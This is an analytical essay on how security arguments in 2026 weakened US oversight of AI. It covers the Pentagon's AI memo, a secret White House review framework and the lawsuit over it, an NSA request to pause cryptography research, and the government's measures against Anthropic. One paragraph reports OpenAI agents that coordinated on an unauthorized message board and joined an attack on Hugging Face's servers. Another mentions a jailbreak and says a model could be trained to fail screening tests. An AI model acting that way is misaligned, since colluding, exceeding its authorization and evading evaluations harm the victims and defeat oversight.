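The best evidence that a security argument can remove a review is a memo on AI strategy that Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. Hegseth heads the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

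Hegseth does not define "alignment". He probably meant what AI researchers mean by it, that a system does what people intend, though officials also use the word for agreement between offices. Whichever he meant, he settled the trade-off in advance for every system, without estimating either risk.

The memo then lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including testing, certification and the approvals a computer system needs to run on a military network. Some of these are themselves security checks. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Wæver argued that calling an issue a security matter gives it the absolute priority that winning has in wartime, and few official documents make that comparison with war so openly.

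Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers in "test and evaluation" as "operational risks", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Military tests are meant to reveal operational risks, such as a targeting system that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. Hegseth was treating delays from testing as the same kind of risk.

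The memo also rewards speed. The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a main criterion for buying them. Managers must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI, and funding will depend mainly on figures for its use and its effect on missions. Hegseth asked for no comparable count of errors or accidents. He did order tests of "model objectivity", but these concern ideological bias.

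It is harder to say how many tests the department has skipped. The board cannot waive laws, and Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress's defence act for 2026 contains binding requirements for AI cybersecurity and for teams to assess AI. Trump also issued a national security memorandum in June that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. Still, Hegseth had explicitly used the race to justify waiving reviews that his own department had required.

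### Whether a race lowers the standard of safety

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, warned in 2025 that talk of an AI race would make governments tolerate more danger. Their argument has five steps.

1. Before anyone can call a system safe, someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. A risk threshold is the level of danger above which people must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of everyday life. His design target was at least a thousand times lower.

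2. In a democracy, the public and its representatives should set that threshold. Starr thought that a technical expert's job ended with measuring the risk, and that experts who also decided how much risk others should bear were a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the United States largely set its safety thresholds through elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus, even during the Cold War.

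3. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI, so AI companies and safety organizations have filled the gap. If they believe that losing to China is the greatest danger, they will accept unreliable systems to avoid it.

4. Changes in vocabulary make the lower standard hard to see, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Some AI developers use the term for much vaguer claims, for example that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", and give no acceptable probability of failure. By contrast, an engineer who certifies a protective system at the second-highest of four standard levels is claiming that it will fail at most once in every thousand times it is needed.

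5. The armed forces then adopt systems that nobody has properly tested for the job. Adversaries exploit the faults, so a country that lowered its standards to get ahead becomes weaker. Civilian industries may inherit the lower standards, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

An Israeli algorithm shows why testing for a particular use matters. It used data from nearby phone towers to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, but did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones. To discover that mistake, testers would have to compare its estimates with the number of people actually in the area, because a general exam of an AI model would not reveal it.

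The January memo supports the prediction that a race would lower standards, but it fits less well with Khlaaf and Myers West's account of who would lower them. They feared that technologists would take the decision away from elected governments. In this case a cabinet secretary made it under an elected president, without a stated limit on acceptable harm or a public debate about one.

AI safety organizations also get much of the blame for the security framing, which is only partly fair. The criticism fits Hendrycks and Amodei, who worry about catastrophic AI and have also argued for staying ahead of China. But the IDAIS statements called for more safety research and international rules, and Hegseth dismissed worries about alignment altogether.

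Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of capability tests has held up less well. They called many of the dangers that AI companies test for speculative, but a year later the Treasury was worried enough about one model's hacking ability to summon the country's leading bankers. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, so nobody can write a traditional safety case for all of them before release. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful, and they are right that these cannot replace tests for a specific military use, so an army needs both.

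A defender of the memo could add that acceptable risk depends on the alternative. If missiles are about to hit a city, its defenders may reasonably use an interceptor that works only 70 percent of the time when they have nothing better. But this justifies a decision about one system in one emergency, whereas Hegseth's instruction covers every AI system in the department, including office software.

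### Whether survival language closes off choices

Legal scholar Gilad Abiri focuses on the policies that governments stop considering. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he describes a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that moving a month faster does more for national security than any risk oversight could reduce, so a country should win the AI race first and make rules later.

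In ordinary politics, legislators can choose among many ways of regulating AI, such as disclosure rules, liability for harm or compulsory tests for a few dangerous uses, and they can make each more or less strict. Abiri argues that when officials equate leadership in AI with national security, these choices become "binary questions of national survival". Anyone who proposes a rule then seems to be helping China, and leniency looks like the only patriotic position.

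Companies have an incentive to encourage the security framing. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both cited national security when they objected to state AI laws in submissions to the White House. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws that May, but it never took effect. Abiri finds a weaker version of this pattern in China, where regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and controls on political content. Leniency in either country then gives the other a reason to relax its own rules.

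Abiri says that sacrificing safety for speed makes sense only if three things are true. A temporary burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, safety rules must slow development enough to matter, and the benefits of arriving first must outweigh the dangers of deploying AI with little oversight.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting American lead is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI as China.

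These figures are less decisive than they look, because two models can both do very well on an exam even if one is better at harder work. A short lead could also be enough if AI began to speed up its own development, as Aschenbrenner expects. Abiri's stronger argument is that a brief advantage is a poor reason to accept permanent dangers, but that depends on how much a country could do with the advantage while it lasted.

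Abiri argues that good regulation often helps companies by reducing uncertainty, and gives environmental standards for cars as an example. The American order is a more direct test of how rules affect companies. Its 30-day review delays a model's release by at most a month, and the company's researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. The company loses sales and its customers have to wait, but the review need not slow research much. A compulsory review that could end in a refusal would burden companies more, which may be why the industry worried about licensing.

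It is also hard to find officials who hold the doctrine in the strong form Abiri describes. Someone who valued a month of speed over any reduction in risk would not have signed an order inviting a 30-day review. Trump weighed speed against risk and chose a compromise, and it was fear of cyberattacks that had put a review on the agenda.

The order ruled out compulsory review. That fits Abiri's argument, but the White House also objected to such review on grounds of free speech and innovation, and Trump may simply dislike regulation. Like most of the politicians Abiri quotes, Trump spoke only of protecting the country's lead and did not say its survival was at stake, so a claim about leadership may be enough to weaken a review.

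Some debate continued, even among the president's allies. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that, days before the cancelled signing, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement asked the president to require testing of advanced models.

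## Secrecy and the loss of outside scrutiny

Steve Bannon and his allies could argue for mandatory testing because reporters had described Trump's draft order in detail. The framework that followed the final order is harder to debate because the White House has not published it, and critics who think the review is too weak or too strict have only leaks to rely on.

Secrecy can remove a question from public deliberation in three ways. People who don't know which rule officials are applying cannot propose a better one. If they know the rule but cannot see the evidence, such as test results, they cannot tell whether officials applied the rule correctly. And if nobody outside the government may contest a decision, a mistake can stand even after someone notices it. A government can withhold the rule, the evidence or the right to contest a decision without withholding the other two. In a spy trial,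 for example, the public may never see some of the evidence, but anyone can read the law and the defendant can appeal.

The type of secrecy matters too. When American officials classify information, they certify that its disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a reason to know may then see it, and anyone who leaks it risks prison. An agency can also withhold an unclassified record. Officials may still show it to whomever they like, but anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and a court can order its release unless one of the law's nine exemptions applies. Companies also keep secrets, such as customer lists and internal test results. FOIA does not apply to companies, and one of its exemptions protects their confidential business information when the government holds a copy.

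### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to produce the classified tests and the voluntary framework. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the tests. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, which probably leaves more of the work to the NSA.

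Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, is suing to see the framework. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. The White House finished the framework around August 1. Two days later an unnamed official told Axios that it was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

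Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly through people briefed on White House meetings, whose accounts Protect Democracy collected from Axios. By these accounts, the framework covers closed-source models (those that only the developer can copy and modify) with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk. It apparently doesn't define these terms clearly, and it leaves out open models. During a 30-day review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, log every use and restrict access by the company's employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the work.

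Some of these provisions need defending. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release arguably matters most for open models. The administration may have a good reason for exempting them, for instance that foreign developers would ignore a voluntary American scheme, but it has not had to give one. Keeping a company's engineers away from their own model for a month could also delay them in finding and fixing its faults. In an August article that Protect Democracy (2026) cited to the court, Mark MacCarthy argued that the review should apply to open models, but he had to acknowledge that little is known about the programme.

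On August 4 the White House went through the framework with selected companies. Protect Democracy's filings do not name them, and the companies left out have not seen the text. The White House has also refused to say which "trusted partners" will get early access to new models, or whether any of them are foreign governments. A software firm may therefore not know that a competitor has been working with a new model for weeks.

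### Who has asked to see it

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish its AI framework. The next month, two Democratic senators asked administration officials how much the industry had influenced it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). A week later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

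These requests are evidence that part of the political audience has not accepted the secrecy. They are little guide to whether people support the review itself, because people cannot endorse or oppose terms they have not read. Protect Democracy does not oppose reviewing models, and its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), calls for rigorous safety and security tests of frontier models.

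Congress had a practical reason to want details. The executive order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, for the government and AI companies to coordinate repairs to software flaws. The companies rely on a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share information about these flaws, and that protection was due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress extended it. A senior official said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The administration therefore needed Congress to vote for an extension to keep the clearinghouse working, but Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the administration had shown Congress neither the terms of the programme nor its legal basis. Similarly, California's legislators faced end-of-session votes on AI standards without having seen the federal standards.

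### The lawsuit and the government's reasons

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the review, and made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also included a request for an index explaining the grounds for anything the agencies withheld. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

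The White House science office made its first release quickly, producing 132 pages by mid-September. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, and Marcus learned only that the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

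Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials still refused to hand over the key documents. Their letter of October 30 came with an index of 30 records, all of which they withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index:

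| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

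"Privilege" here covers communications with the president, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of November 6, and no court appears to have ruled on them by early December.

In August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified. That is hard to reconcile with the national security claim, because FOIA's national security exemption protects only properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document afterwards. American rules have long allowed officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part. Judges seldom overrule the government on what would damage national security. But an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government maintains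 that none of the 60 pages contains such a part. This is difficult to believe of the framework, because the published order already sets out its main terms.

The other grounds for withholding the framework are also open to doubt. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it seems ill-suited to a document that officials wrote themselves. The privilege for internal deliberation protects frank discussion before officials make a decision, but the framework is the decision itself. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had circulated it widely. The judge also warned against governing by "secret law". The present White House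 has likewise shown its framework to private companies.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft order, since the draft includes lawyers' discussions from before the president signed. However, officials cited this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either nobody has written a final statement of that authority, or the search did not find one. A programme needs substantial legal authority if it can keep a product off the market, though it may not need much if it is truly voluntary.

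The dates of the 28 messages show that officials began telling labs which partners could have early access before settling the rules for choosing those partners. They began on June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework.

The withholding is an extraordinary measure if the exemptions do not apply, because officials have then set aside a duty to disclose and given national security as a reason. An agency that applies the exemptions correctly is following ordinary law.

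Even a victory in court may come too late to be useful. Protect Democracy got a refusal only after 84 days and a lawsuit, which is fast by recent standards. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. He also writes that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, long enough for five consecutive 30-day reviews. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that information about the framework could become outdated within weeks because companies release new models so often.

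### A pause that stayed private for months

Encryption protects data such as bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time. On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. According to Digg's summary of an earlier New York Times report, the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

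These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. On December 2 the NSA publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods based on different mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled financial markets, and that the administration and the labs coordinated their statements to calm people.

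In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They did not mention a request to pause, but defended the research by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

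Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had made a similar case that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Goldwasser wants researchers to disclose such findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Cryptographers have long trusted a method only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it.

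American intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. Their concern and Goldwasser's support opposite conclusions about a pause. A pause makes sense if the American labs are years ahead of everyone else, because theft would then be China's quickest way to get these results. But if others would soon find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause mainly delays defenders. The joint statement contains some evidence for Goldwasser's side, since two companies made such findings independently within a short period. This evidence is not conclusive, because both companies are among the world's leaders and may be well ahead of labs elsewhere.

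Some secrecy was clearly justified. If the labs had published their methods in the summer, attackers could have used them before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Even announcing that the weaknesses existed would have encouraged attackers to look for them. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later, once a repair is ready. But no single company can repair a weakness in widely used mathematics. Every bank, hospital and software firm that relies on the vulnerable method has to replace it, and they cannot all be told in secret, so secrecy can only allow time to prepare a public warning.

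It is hard to judge whether the government used that time well. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, but the labs are withholding the dates of their discoveries, so it is unclear how long everyone else went without the information. In the meantime, independent cryptographers could not check how serious the findings were or argue that the NSA's request was a mistake. Because the request was private rather than a published order, there was no formal decision to appeal.

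### Models the government turned down

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models, say how many there were or explain what was wrong with them. He is not sure why the administration keeps this secret.

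This account comes from one journalist and names no sources, and some of it may refer to the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department publicly restricted in June. If there were others, the review is voluntary mostly in name. A company might also choose to withdraw a model after a bad result, in which case the review would have worked as intended. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, or whether officials were punishing a company they disliked.

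A developer with a similar model would want the missing information so it could check for the same fault. Investors would want it too, and the Protect Democracy complaint notes that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing very large public share offerings. A company whose model is rejected may not want to disclose it, because the news could damage its reputation and its relations with the agency that will review its next model.

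VandeHei calls the cooperation he describes "smart, proactive thinking". That is a reasonable view of the cryptography case, in which the companies reported a danger and the government eventually warned the public. It is harder to apply to the rejected models, because nobody outside the process knows enough about them to judge whether the decisions were smart.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues that secrecy and AI make each other's problems worse. National security decisions are already a black box, because outsiders see at most what the government does, not its reasons. Many AI systems are also black boxes, and even their developers often can't explain why they produced a particular answer. When a security agency relies on such a system, it becomes harder to ensure that the agency's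 decisions are lawful, competent and well justified.

Secrecy and opacity compound because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. If a bank uses an opaque model to decide who gets a loan, outsiders can compare thousands of its decisions and discover that it treats some groups unfairly. If an intelligence officer secretly decides whom to put under surveillance, an inspector with the right clearance can ask the officer to explain. But when an opaque model chooses the surveillance targets in secret, outsiders have no decisions to compare, and the officer may be able to tell the inspector only that the model recommended them.

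Deeks is mainly concerned with AI that security agencies use. Her argument applies less well to the review of commercial models, because most of them eventually go on sale and anyone can then test them. It applies best to models that the government rejects or that only agencies and trusted partners may use. If the NSA's tests wrongly cleared a model restricted to those users, few people would be able to notice.

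One of 2026's worst AI incidents shows how much outsiders can learn about an opaque system when they have the records. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, on the same day that the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. The two groups reconstructed how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and how about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had invited the groups in, and another company might not have. But Protect Democracy rightly points out that the people now studying this failure cannot find out whether the government's official framework tests for it.

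### How far the case for secrecy reaches

The usual argument for keeping tests secret is that people can game them. Suppose the government reviews any model that solves at least 40 of 100 hacking problems. A company that had seen the problems could avoid the review by training its model to fail them while keeping its general ability to hack, so the model would be as dangerous as before. Published problems can also give attackers ideas, especially if the problems involve software that people still use.

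These are strong reasons to hide the test problems, and probably the exact threshold, but they do not justify hiding which dangers the tests cover, who checks the tests for mistakes or what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. Universities keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. The risk of gaming is a particularly weak reason to withhold the framework from the public, because the companies with the most to gain from a loophole have already seen it.

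Another argument for secrecy is that it encourages companies to be candid. The labs might have told the NSA less about their cryptographic findings, or told it later, if they had expected the press to report them the next day. This is a good reason to protect what companies report in confidence, at least for a time, but it is not a reason to keep secret the rules that officials write for themselves.

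Applied to each case, these arguments justify quite different amounts of secrecy:

| Item | Good reason for secrecy | What the government or the labs could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | Developers could game them and attackers could learn from them | The dangers they cover, and who checks them |
| Review framework | Only for passages that would reveal a classified threshold | The rest of the text and its legal basis |
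| Trusted partners | Thieves would know where to find unreleased models | How officials choose them, how many there are, and whether any are foreign governments |
| Cryptographic findings | Attackers could use the methods | Roughly when the labs made them |
| Request to pause | It would have hinted at the weaknesses before the public warning | Since December 2, what the NSA asked for and who agreed |
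| Rejected models | Details of a dangerous ability or an unrepaired flaw | The number of rejections and the general reasons |

The trusted partners who get early access to unreleased models are the most difficult case. A small firm among them might protect a valuable model badly, so publishing the partners' names would help thieves. But early access is also a commercial favour from the government, and secrecy about who receives it makes favouritism hard to detect. The government could publish the criteria now and the names after each model's release, when there is less to steal. Alternatively, it could let outside evaluators with security clearances check the list.

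The administration could also say how long it intends to keep each of these secrets. In another article that Protect Democracy submitted to the court, the writer warned that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance" without public input. This concern is realistic because companies and agencies have already begun to organize their work around the process. A later Congress that wanted to replace the process would first need to learn what it is.

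## Emergency and discretionary powers used on AI companies

Companies can decline to take part in the White House's review framework, but Anthropic could not opt out of the two harshest measures that the Trump administration took against an AI company in 2026. The Defense Department declared it a "supply chain risk" in February and March, and the Commerce Department used export controls in June to keep foreigners from using two of its models. Officials relied mostly on laws that Congress had passed years earlier, so it is not obvious that either measure was extraordinary.

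### How a power already in statute can be extraordinary

Suppose a city's law lets fire inspectors close a dangerous building after visiting it. An inspector who closes a nightclub with blocked exits is using that power in the ordinary way. An inspector who closes a newspaper's office for storing too much paper, when no office has ever been closed for that, is going beyond the power's usual use, even if the wording of the law allows it. An inspector who closes the office without visiting it is breaking the rule that requires a visit first.

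Breaking a rule counts as an extraordinary measure if the official cites security as the reason. Stretching a power is harder to judge, because legislators often write laws broadly so that officials can handle unforeseen problems. One test is to compare the official's action with the usual way of getting the same result. If the usual way involves a published standard, advance notice or a chance to reply, and the official has avoided these, the person affected has lost as much protection as if the official had suspended a rule. The measure is then extraordinary, even if a court later finds it lawful.

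Some laws allow officials to set aside the normal procedure. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an agency normally has to notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. But the head of the agency can delay the notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

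### Why the Pentagon turned on a supplier

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed.

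Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Hegseth replied that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Both sides had a serious point. A manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the customer does, but a commander can't phone a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed an arrangement much like that, in which the department would call in real time whenever it wanted an exception.

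On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

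Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal paperwork followed on March 3, under two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the 2018 act, refers to "any person". Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

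### Two courts and two answers

On August 27, Lin ruled that Hegseth had violated the 2010 law and the Constitution. The ban on contractors was the simplest issue, because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it. They asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

The designation itself failed for several reasons. Lin read the 2010 law as a defence against hidden sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters left this out. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

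Michael also got an important fact wrong when he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Yet the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a contract. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they should have heard from the company before acting.

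A month later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had looked at similar incidents and thought them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

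The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

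Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her reading seems better because most of the words before "manipulate" describe hostile acts, though the phrase "any person" gives the majority some support.

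The two statutes differ, so both courts could be right about them. Their views of the Constitution are much harder to reconcile, since both designations arose from the same events. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while Katsas saw a customer rejecting a supplier that refused an essential contract term. Lin found no emergency that could excuse skipping a hearing. Katsas thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and let it object afterwards.

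That later process was not very reassuring. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it received the formal determination on March 19, ten days after it went to court. MLex reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon then considered the objections itself and upheld its own decision.

Courts are a legal audience for a security claim, and in this case one court accepted the claim and the other did not. The appeals judges had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Judges who reason this way only have to decide that assessing the threat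 is the secretary's job, whether or not they find it convincing themselves.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

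Anthropic could argue its case openly because the government filed its whole record on Lin's public docket. The 2010 law lets the secretary limit what he discloses about a designation, and if he does, it bars federal courts from reviewing action "under such authority". Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. Even so, the secretary could have made the case much harder to bring by limiting disclosure.

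### What the designation did to public debate

If Lin is right, officials acted mainly to make an example of a critic, not out of fear for national security. But the security label still gave them powers they would otherwise have lacked. A department that is annoyed with a supplier can stop buying from it, but to shut the supplier out of federal contracts, it normally has to go through debarment, which includes notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth avoided that procedure by calling Anthropic a security risk.

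The dispute was also about safety, because Anthropic was warning that its product was not fit for a particular use. A customer and the public would normally want to hear that kind of warning. In a brief that Lin cites, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who understand the technology best. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them afraid of what might happen if they stayed. When Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

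This evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and its supporters, and the company has kept speaking publicly. In September, while both cases were pending, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development. But Anthropic is rich and had a court injunction from late March. A small contractor that doubted its model was safe for a military task would have more reason to keep the doubt to itself.

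### The export directive of June 12

The Commerce Department's order had the opposite aim, since it restricted the use of AI models. Days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, with limits on sensitive uses, and Mythos 5 to selected organizations that defend computer systems. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models now needed an export licence. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the requirement applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign person inside it.

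Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. The order therefore also cut off Americans, including people using Mythos to defend critical infrastructure.

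A report of a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, triggered the order. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report, attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon, who told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with officials on the day of the order, although he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The official who spoke to Axios said a company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, but the Financial Times named Fable as the model involved.

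The same official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and had failed. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. But another official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the standoff. Anthropic could do little to speed up the government's defences. It could work on the jailbreak, but security experts said this would take weeks, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks. The ban proved temporary, but neither condition for lifting it was a published rule that another developer could plan around.

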